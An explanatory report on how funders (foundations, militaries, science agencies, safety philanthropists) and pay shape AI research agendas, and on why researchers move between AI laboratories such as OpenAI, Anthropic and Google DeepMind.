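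Ten organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and Gebru's DAIR. TIME reports that DAIR investigates the technology industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many in poorer countries, and the ideologies behind AGI. Another grantee is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded, so the fund does not require the complete break with industry that Abdalla and Abdalla recommend for universities. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how they want to direct AI.

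Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* goes further in handing over decisions by requiring the people most affected by AI to define a project's goals and lead the work. Teachers might draw up rules for AI in schools, for example, or workers might challenge an employer's surveillance system. Applicants can also propose datasets, audits and tests that reflect the needs of neglected groups. Projects that use openly available models have priority over those that use closed ones. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million per project, and the total budget could fund 10 of the largest or about 130 of the smallest.

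The competition excludes projects that only do research and those that mainly teach people to use AI or promote its use. Most winners will therefore probably try to change how institutions use AI rather than which scientific questions researchers study. This makes sense if the main problem is a lack of power. But even a successful programme might leave the research agenda of the largest laboratories mostly unchanged.

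The OpenAI Foundation takes a different approach to some of the same communities. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), more than six times Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants. The recipients can use any company's products or none, but the grants are meant to explore how AI can help them. A group that has already decided it doesn't want AI would fit better with Humanity AI, which funds efforts to resist unwanted systems.

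Humanity AI also has an accountability problem. The Ford Foundation has a $16 billion endowment, and the public does not elect its trustees. The ten foundations picked the five subjects, restricted the open competition to projects for communities in the United States, and wrote the selection rules. Like Tallinn and Moskovitz, they have delegated some decisions but kept control of the money. But their rules give people outside the foundations more influence over each project's goals.

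### Military money in university research

Government funding does not necessarily serve the public better, even though voters can remove a government. Governments have agendas too, and military ones have shaped AI research since Rosenblatt's perceptron. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the US Department of Defense invites academics to apply for money. They downloaded 46,175 funding documents from a government website and kept the Defense Department's, which left 7,187 from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search these and group them by subject, then read a selection closely.

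They were especially interested in basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in mind. Many academics find it easier to accept military money for this than for weapons. The funding calls often blur the difference between the two. One fellowship asks for ambitious "blue sky" research but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Another, for research on laser sensing, suggests the results could help artillery find targets. A third offers money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

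Widder and colleagues also noticed a recurring pattern they call the "one small problem" caveat. In a call, the funder celebrates progress in some military technology, admits that a difficulty remains, and uses it to justify funding more research. For example, a funder might praise drones that recognise vehicles, then ask for drones that can recognise them through smoke.

Some universities depend heavily on military funding. Carnegie Mellon, a leading centre of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. Its computer science school distinguishes weapons research from other military work, but it did not count an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

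Funding calls show what officials hope to fund, which may differ from what researchers do with the money. A mathematician can mention the navy in an application and then continue the same research. Widder and colleagues did not track how researchers used the grants, and they think the influence runs both ways, because officials also borrow ideas from academics when they write the calls. Still, nobody could do a similar study of how Google or OpenAI chooses its projects, because companies don't have to publish their internal funding decisions.

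The evidence of an effect on research is better in the study of language. Widder and colleagues cite work by Gururaja and others, who found that the Defense Department changed the field when it moved from patient funding to benchmarks. A patient funder supports a group for years and accepts that the results may be hard to compare. With a benchmark, every team attempts the same task on the same data and gets a score. The scores make failure harder to hide, and they helped researchers find out which methods worked. They also encourage researchers to work on whatever the test measures. If a translation test rewards matching a reference text word for word, a team may gain more from copying the reference's phrasing than from conveying the meaning better.

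Large technology companies may have reinforced a focus on performance that public money helped to create. Birhane and colleagues argued that the field's dominant values, such as performance, suit these companies. But military officials had been paying language researchers to compete on measured performance long before the companies dominated the field.

### Science budgets and the renamed institutes

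Civilian science agencies can be just as political. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science at American universities, began cancelling grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including projects on diversity and misinformation. It ended more than 1,000 that spring. Researchers who study racial bias in AI had particular reason to worry, because officials could easily class their work as diversity research.

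The White House then asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion. This is an advantage of public funding, since no legislature can overrule a company or private foundation that stops funding a subject. But a research group that loses its grant in April may have broken up by the time Congress passes a budget the following January.

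The government institutes that test advanced AI have changed direction too. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Its later spending partly supports his claim. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, so it was still interested in the risk of losing control of AI.

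The American change was more openly ideological. In March 2025 the US institute removed references to safety and fairness from its agreement with outside researchers, and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and also gave the centre the job of opposing burdensome foreign rules for American technology. The centre was still supposed to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Both governments therefore kept many of the safety donors' concerns among their priorities, but gave less priority to fairness, which matters more to AI ethics researchers.

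## Do funders change what researchers work on?

Funders of AI research may mostly be selecting people who already planned to do the work, but supporters of all four views assume that funders can steer it. Critics of the industry think company money draws academics away from awkward questions, and safety donors hope their grants will get more people working on neglected ones. The officials who rewrote the priorities of American science agencies expected scientists to follow them. Few studies can separate steering from selection, and some of the best are from medicine.

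### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Many NIH grants let scientists propose their own subject. For a targeted grant, the NIH picks a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, sets aside roughly $2–3 million and invites applications.

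In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) compared NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. This works a little like a lottery, so later differences between winners and losers probably come from the money. Myers found that the winners published more and that their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

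Myers also estimated the price of a change of direction by looking at who entered each competition. Someone who ignores $3 million for research far from their usual subject, but competes for $2 million close to it, reveals something about how costly they find it to move. To measure the distance, Myers used an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, such as a past paper and a call for applications:

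Similarity = sum over all topics of (topic's weight in the first document × its weight in the second)

Topic's weight = how heavily the document uses the topic ÷ √(how common the topic is in all documents)

Multiplying the two weights removes the square root, so a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times as much. Two papers about the Zika virus therefore look much more alike than two papers that both mention cells.

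By this measure, scientists would make even the small move of one standard deviation further from their past work only if the funding they could expect rose fourfold. In an example in Myers's appendix, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and a trial of a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. In the abstract of an early version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the extra cost of such a move at $1 million a year. Myers estimated that scientists would want about $4 million for a 30% change of subject, which is much more than the NIH's common grants provide.

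Familiarity with the subject mattered more than the money on offer. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted grants may still be worthwhile, because Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists, which could more than cover the extra cost. But that benefit comes from who applies rather than from changing what researchers want to work on.

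### Evidence from other funders

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) found similar behaviour among 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those whose funder had chosen the subject changed their interests more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own. Both groups tended to return to their old interests when the funding ended.

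Mancuso's Swedish study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared winners of targeted grants with rejected applicants and with similar researchers who never applied. Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but the rejected ones moved at about the same rate as the winners. Writing a proposal may give people ideas that they pursue without the grant, in which case a funder can redirect researchers it never pays. Or people may apply because they are already moving in that direction, in which case a funder that looks only at its winners will take credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Mancuso doesn't claim to have settled which explanation is right.

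Researchers can also reword their existing plans to match a funder's new priorities. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the papers that resulted. The funding programmes had changed the project descriptions more than the papers. An AI safety donor who judged their influence by reading applications could therefore overestimate it.

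The size and length of a grant seem to make little difference to how researchers work. Myers and Tham (*Money, Time, and Grant Design*, 2023) offered American professors hypothetical grants with randomly chosen amounts and durations, then asked how they would change their research. Realistic changes of 15–30% in amount or duration altered the chance of choosing a particular strategy, such as taking on riskier projects, by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that a grant's design matters mainly because it affects who applies. The hypothetical grants didn't restrict the subject of the research, so the experiment provides little evidence about grants that do.

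### How far this carries over to AI

AI researchers are probably cheaper to redirect than virologists. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas a safety experiment can run on the same chips as any other AI experiment, and programming skills transfer easily. Safety funders also spend heavily on students and recent graduates, who have less specialised knowledge to give up than the people in Myers's estimates, who already had a research record.

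Industry salaries draw researchers away from safety work, and safety grants often have to compete with them. The effects of funding faded in medicine, and the same could happen in AI safety, because a researcher whose one-year grant ends may go back to building products.

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that pushing researchers into unfamiliar areas may make their work less influential, and that the best way to promote a subject may be to fund people who already study it. This is sensible advice for cancer research, but it is of limited use in a new field, where there are few such people to fund.

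Safety funders could compare winners and losers much as Myers did. For example, they could follow the projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed in 2026 and compare what the 33 funded applicants do next with what the 58 unfunded ones do. Unless donors simply picked the best projects, this would be more informative than asking the 33 whether the money helped.

### Twenty years of safety grants

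The closest thing to a long-run record for AI safety is a dataset published in July 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, papers and 79 grants totalling about $764 million. It can show whether funding or research came first, but not what would have happened without the funding.

Public funding grew quickly after 2023, when governments began setting up AI safety institutes. Governments account for about $339 million of the dataset's total and philanthropies for about $415 million. The dataset's compiler thinks governments overtook philanthropies around 2023, but this is doubtful because the dataset seems to undercount philanthropic spending. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $409 million in 2025 alone, including some on other catastrophic risks, which is more than twice what the dataset lists for Coefficient over its whole history. Some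 of the government entries are also budgets that had been announced but not yet spent.

Grants for AI governance, which covers the laws and institutions that control AI, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Donors began increasing these grants well before ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, although the dataset's compiler links the increase to ChatGPT. The total had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that November.

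The increase was also proportionally smaller than it looks from those two numbers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. This grant doesn't seem to be spread over those five years in the yearly governance figures. With $11 million added to each year, funding rose about 2.4 times between 2020 and 2023, rather than twelvefold.

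Funding for AI governance grew before the number of governance papers did, as we would expect if donors were creating the field. However, grants normally come before the papers they fund, and counting preprints misses much of the policy work that appears in reports and briefings.

Interpretability shows the opposite pattern, and the dataset's most striking claim is that attention to it runs 37 times ahead of its grants. The calculation is:

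Attention ratio = papers on a subject ÷ (grants for that subject × average papers per dollar across the field)

Interpretability had about 1,200 papers from 2021 to 2025 and $1.04 million in grants. If the average subject had 31 papers per $1 million, it would have 32 papers with the same funding. Interpretability had about 37 times that number.

The $1.04 million is the weak point because it leaves out what companies spend on their own interpretability teams, and Anthropic's alone must cost many times that amount. It also leaves out investment, including $50 million for the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Adding just that $50 million, with the average unchanged, would reduce the ratio from 37 to about 0.75.

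Many grants that support interpretability probably have other labels. In the dataset, $326 million is labelled field-building, which covers courses, fellowships, events and career grants that bring people into a field. A fellow may spend the whole programme on interpretability. Another $84 million isn't assigned to a specific safety subject. The 37-fold gap therefore doesn't show that interpretability is short of money. It is consistent with the idea that companies and researchers' own curiosity did more than earmarked grants to make the subject popular.

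### The decline of agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations try to work out mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, before anyone builds one. One problem they study is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this research its focus in 2013, and the field was once central to AI safety.

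Foundational work has since become a small specialty. In the dataset, foundational and strategic work fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, although the first figure is six of only nine events. In a 2025 list of safety organisations, about 8 of 620 technical staff work in agent foundations. MIRI itself gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024.

Donors may have caused the shift from theory to experiments. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, preferred experiments on existing systems, and a student choosing a subject in 2021 could see that fellowships were available for that work. But large neural networks were improving rapidly by then, and many researchers had concluded that advanced AI would come from them rather than from a theory of ideal agents. Experiments on real models also gave quicker answers than theory did.

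In the dataset, agent foundations received more grant money per paper than the field's average, which suggests that a lack of money was not the main cause of its decline. This evidence is weak, because hard mathematics may produce papers slowly however well donors fund it. Still, the most likely explanation is that the success of large models persuaded donors and researchers at about the same time. The donors' preferences then probably made the decline faster and steeper. In Olazaran's history of the perceptron, funders similarly reinforced a judgement that many researchers were already making.

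Mathematical safety research continues. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a list of open problems and points them to a dedicated conference, ILIAD. The paper also names Coefficient and SFF among the grantmakers that support AI safety.

### What safety researchers say changed their careers

Safety donors try hardest to change what people do through field-building. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a research project, BlueDot Impact runs courses, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice. One team at Coefficient Giving has funded all three, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya, a member of that team, argues for such programmes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

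The main evidence is a survey the team ran in 2023. Its 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff at AI companies and safety organisations. Each listed the four most important influences on their career, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
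|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The question had no list of suggested answers, which is a strength because people could credit a partner or their own curiosity, as some did. The figure for MATS is low partly because the programme was still new in 2023.

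The bigger problem is that only people who joined the field answered. Suppose 1,000 students take a safety course, and 60 of them join the field along with 40 people who never took it. A survey of those 100 people could find that 60% name the course as an influence, even if 50 of the 60 had decided on a safety career before they enrolled. The survey would also miss the 940 students who did something else, including anyone the course put off.

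Coefficient also chose the respondents, and it was more likely to know about people who had come through programmes it funded. Some respondents probably hoped for a grant from Coefficient, which gave them a reason to be generous about its projects. A funder that supports most of the well-known routes into a field will also appear in many career stories, even if each route makes little difference.

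The individual stories that Asya collected suggest that the programmes often affect when people enter the field and what they work on. Someone gave Marius, who later founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, received a grant in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. During that period he concluded that nobody was testing models for a particular kind of deception, and he started Apollo to do it. Donors can't take much credit for his interest in AI safety, which predated the grant by years, but they may have influenced when he acted on it and which problem he chose. One of Asya's colleagues says that a career grant and a fellowship sped up a move into AI governance that would probably have happened anyway.

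This matters for what Asya calls the multiplier effect, the idea that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety adds a whole career to the field as well as your own. If the friend already had a 70% chance of joining, persuading them adds only 0.3 of a career on average. That could still be an excellent return on a few weeks of persuasion, but it would be a poor one on years of work for each recruit.

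Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also disagree about timing. One expects AI to match the best human experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Another replies that newcomers can contribute without five years of experience, especially with AI to help them.

Asya also accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to the public or giving influence to the wrong people, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. Overall, Asya thinks the benefits have been much larger. The survey can't establish that, because it covered influences on careers, not the results of the work.

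A better test would compare applicants whom MATS or a similar programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected applicants were working in AI safety a few years later, the programme would mainly be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway, whereas if few were, it would be changing people's careers.

### How many people work on AI safety

The best-known estimate, from September 2025, put the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year, and a projection at that rate gives nearly 800 by December 2026.

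The estimate probably misses many people. It counts staff at organisations that work on safety, so it leaves out academics who study the same problems under another name. It omits several Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the centre had about 18 technical staff, but the estimate listed 10. The estimate also overcounts in places. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. At one Cambridge centre listed with 25 people, a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

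Even if the field has twice the estimated 1,100 people, it is small compared with its funding. Coefficient's field-building team gave away $150 million in 2025, or about $136,000 for each person in the estimate. Some of that money went to other risks or to people outside the count, so the field received less than that per person. But a donor spending this much could plausibly affect who enters such a small field in a way the NIH could not with a single $3 million competition.

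The growth alone doesn't show that funders changed what researchers work on. ChatGPT came out a few months before the fastest increase in public concern about AI, and company safety teams were hiring at the same time. Some of the 700 people who joined between the two estimates would have done so without any help from philanthropists.

### Whether grantees can afford to disagree

Dependence on one funder may also affect what researchers are willing to say. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an organisation to watch for early signs that people are losing control of AI, recommends philanthropic funding because it would keep the organisation independent of the companies it monitors. But it warns that safety philanthropy has its own assumptions about what the risks are and when they will arrive, which could affect what the organisation looks for and how it describes its findings. Donors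 can also withdraw their money faster than voters can change a government.

A donor can change what researchers work on without threatening anyone. The head of a small institute that gets 70% of its budget from one foundation may decide to postpone a paper criticizing the foundation's strategy, and nobody outside the institute will ever know about the paper.

The best causal evidence comes from economics. In early 2025 news organisations reported that US agencies were screening research for a list of flagged words, including "diversity" and "women". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined 28,081 economics working papers to see how researchers responded. They compared American universities that got a larger share of their research money from the federal government with those that got a smaller share.

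After the list appeared, papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use a flagged word when discussing gender, race or the environment. Roughly half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, so economists changed more than their wording. The decline also appeared among papers that acknowledged no federal money. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the decline better than cancelled grants.

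The result depends somewhat on how the study classifies researchers. When it followed individual authors and looked only at each author's own university, the effect fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was larger when the study used the universities of the whole team.

Safety researchers may be more exposed to pressure from funders than these economists, many of whom have tenure and can write a paper without a grant. But donors don't publish lists of forbidden words, and a private foundation can't threaten a whole university system. In the nearest equivalent in AI safety, SFF withdrew support from John Wentworth over his public statements. Other grantees will have noticed, although one case can't show how many now keep quiet.

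Funders and grantees can also agree because funders choose people who already share their priorities. *How a few foundations shape academic culture* (Tan, 2026) makes this argument about the humanities, arts and social sciences in the United States, where 25 foundations provide nearly 80% of disclosed private funding. Tan thinks large funders make like-minded scholars more prominent without changing what anyone wants to study. The evidence is mostly the wording of grants, which shows what foundations support but not what scholars believed beforehand. If AI safety donors also mostly fund people who already agree with them, few grantees need to censor themselves.

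Safety donors can reply that they fund disagreement. The S-Process can fund unpopular projects, and SFF has used it to support MIRI, which is far more pessimistic than most of the field. Safety researchers also argue openly about whether to pause AI development or work closely with the companies. These examples are good evidence against a general ban on dissent, but most involve disagreements that at least one donor finds interesting, and criticism of the donors themselves is a harder test of whether they tolerate dissent.

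Companies could soon become part of the same problem. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees with shares may also give large sums. Some of this money will probably go to organisations that evaluate or criticise AI companies. If relying on this money discourages dissent, groups that call for binding limits on companies such as Anthropic should grow more slowly over the next few years than groups whose work the companies find useful. They could also grow more slowly because donors think the other groups' work is better.

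A researcher who disagrees with one funder is safer if another will pay for the same work. Government grants and foundations with no stake in AI companies help provide that alternative. SFF and Coefficient are less independent of each other than they used to be. Jaan Tallinn is still SFF's largest donor, but Manifund reports that Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, also helped fund SFF's main 2026 round.

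## Why AI researchers move between laboratories

A researcher who disagrees with the leaders of an AI company can leave more easily than most grantees can, because rival laboratories are nearly always hiring. If researchers choose employers by their values, a company that neglects safety or stops publishing will lose good people to its competitors, but if they mostly follow pay, the richest company can hire them regardless of its values. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* adds several other motives, including shares in a company about to go public, computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to choose a technical approach. Most moves involve more than one of these motives, so the best evidence comes from people whose motives conflicted.

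### Leaving OpenAI over safety

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in January 2021. According to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), they left because they thought AI development had become heedless and irresponsible under Sam Altman. Dario Amodei gave a somewhat different explanation in 2024, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

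Distrust of Altman also seems to have mattered. Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, were among the staff who compiled memos about him. The New Yorker described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Such distrust is hard to separate from concern about safety, since someone who doubts a leader's honesty will also doubt their promises about safety.

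Pay is a poor explanation for why the founders left one of the world's leading laboratories. Their shares are now worth billions, but Anthropic had no product in 2021. Joining Anthropic today is much weaker evidence of a person's values. Its shares could be worth a fortune after a stock market listing, so a person who cares about safety and a person who cares about money might accept the same offer. A source told Axios that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

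Several people left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns about safety. Jan Leike, who had led its Superalignment team with Sutskever, said when he left that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, suggested when she resigned that the company was sowing divisions among its own people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, which makes his refusal unusually good evidence that his concern was sincere. OpenAI later dropped its threat to the shares.

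John Schulman's case is less clear. He had helped launch ChatGPT and left OpenAI in August 2024 after almost nine years (Fortune, 2024). He said he was going to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and hands-on technical work, but added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, so counting the move as a protest against OpenAI would contradict his own account. He left Anthropic about six months later.

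OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave in 2023, but their aim then was to bring back Altman after the board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid". Microsoft offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and the prospect of losing so many people helped force the board to reinstate him, according to Fortune (2023). Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so staff had a financial reason to want Altman back as well as loyalty to him.

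### Why counts of moves can mislead

Individual stories can't show how common such motives are. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to count moves between laboratories. It reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It also reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire has a commercial interest in the subject because it invests in AI companies and uses its data to help them recruit.

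DeepMind's staff were almost as likely to stay as Anthropic's, yet far more people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. A difference in company size could explain this. Suppose that one firm has 5,000 engineers and another has 500, and that in one year 2% of each firm's engineers move to the other. The large firm loses 100 people and gains 10, a ratio of 10 to 1 in the small firm's favour, even though engineers at both firms were equally likely to switch.

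Dividing the number of moves from each firm by the size of its staff removes the distortion. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team explains some of the DeepMind ratio, but gives no adjusted figure. If SignalFire's OpenAI ratio also compares raw numbers of moves, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, the adjusted ratio would be about 2.7 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

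Zeki Data, a British company, published a newer count in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

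These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing, because a growing company has to replace the people who leave and hire extra ones as well:

Arrivals per departure = 1 + (annual growth in staff ÷ share of staff who leave each year)

About 9% of engineers leave large technology companies each year, according to SignalFire (2026). The table uses Zeki's growth rates to show what would happen if 10% left every laboratory:

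| Company | Average annual growth in research and engineering staff | Arrivals per departure if 10% left each year | Arrivals per departure in Zeki's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Growth alone would therefore give Anthropic more than four times DeepMind's ratio, even if staff left both at the same rate. But Anthropic's actual ratio is higher than its growth predicts, and OpenAI's is lower. The actual ratios imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and about 21% of OpenAI's left in a year. These rates are rough because the growth figures are averages over several years, but they suggest that Anthropic is better at keeping people.

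SignalFire got much lower ratios for a broader group of engineers in 2025. OODA Loop gives them as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. The ranking matches Zeki's and is more reliable than any of the individual ratios. Anthropic's figure is hard to believe, because SignalFire's retention rate implies that roughly 10% of its staff left each year, and with a ratio of 2.68 the company would have grown by only 17% a year.

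The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12 to 2 may be exaggerated too. Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of the quarter that Zeki uses for comparison. Researchers from Brain who then changed the employer on their public profiles could look like new recruits, which would make the starting ratio too high.

### Why people leave Google DeepMind

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If concern about safety had caused most of the departures, Anthropic should have attracted far more of these people than the other two, but Meta and OpenAI together hired 35%. Anthropic's share may also partly reflect its rapid growth, which gave it many jobs to fill.

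Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Fortune other reasons: large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing. The destinations fit the financial reasons fairly well. Meta could offer cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise sharply in value. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is already listed and so large that its shares are unlikely to rise as much.

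Some researchers objected to the work itself. DeepMind had become famous for scientific projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but Google increasingly wanted it to improve and sell Gemini, its main family of AI models. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". By July 2026 DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold2 authors to other work, including Gemini.

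In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, by introducing a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, points out that the rules coincided with the worsening ratio. Other things changed in the same period, though, including the competition for staff.

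Complaints about product work and secrecy explain a decision to start a new company better than a move to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both of those companies sell products and keep many of their training methods secret. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop. Even for founders, it is hard to tell the appeal of freedom from the appeal of money, since Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

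The departures can also exaggerate how many researchers DeepMind has lost. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left since its publication in 2021, so 55% had stayed for about five years. That share isn't unusually low. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), just over 52% of engineers at the technology companies studied had stayed for four years.

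The number of specialists in language and multimodal models at DeepMind was rising, although Zeki reported a net loss of them. They made up 19.2% of the people leaving and 15.6% of those joining, but DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff was probably falling.

DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a competitor for six to 12 months while continuing to pay them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). This delays some moves and probably discourages others, so the number of departures may understate how many researchers want to leave.

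### What scientists will pay for freedom

A study of biologists provides better evidence that scientists will accept lower pay for the freedom to do research. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) used data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. Among the offers made to the same person, those with more scientific freedom tended to pay less, even when Stern left out university jobs.

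Comparing offers made to the same person matters because the best scientists can often get both freedom and high pay. Suppose that Ana has one offer of $100,000 from a company that would let her publish and another of $115,000 from one that wouldn't. Ben, whom employers rate more highly, has similar offers of $140,000 and $160,000. If Ana takes the better-paid job and Ben takes the freer one, the person with more freedom earns $25,000 more. But Ben has given up $20,000 for that freedom, and Ana would have had to give up $15,000. Stern found the negative relationship between freedom and pay only after allowing for such differences between people.

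Biologists' willingness to give up thousands of dollars doesn't show that AI researchers would give up millions. Some of OpenAI's top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop people joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Sutskever co-founded after he left.

Someone who already has $20 million can more easily put freedom or safety ahead of pay. But a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers told Axios that even these clients often worry about their careers becoming less lucrative. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their own work, which gives them a reason to earn as much as they can now.

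### What Meta's money bought

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally made lucrative offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere to join Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. He had to overcome Meta's poor reputation among AI researchers. In a 2019 survey of which organisations they trusted to develop AI in the public interest, Facebook, as the company was then called, came last among the American technology companies (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

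The offers nevertheless attracted people. Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, and according to Zeki's figures, Meta gained staff overall in 2025. In August 2026 it was still hiring well-known researchers, including Luke Metz from OpenAI. Metz had rejoined OpenAI earlier that year after a period at the start-up Thinking Machines, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. A company can evidently still hire when survey respondents distrust it, although the people who accepted Meta's offers may never have shared that distrust.

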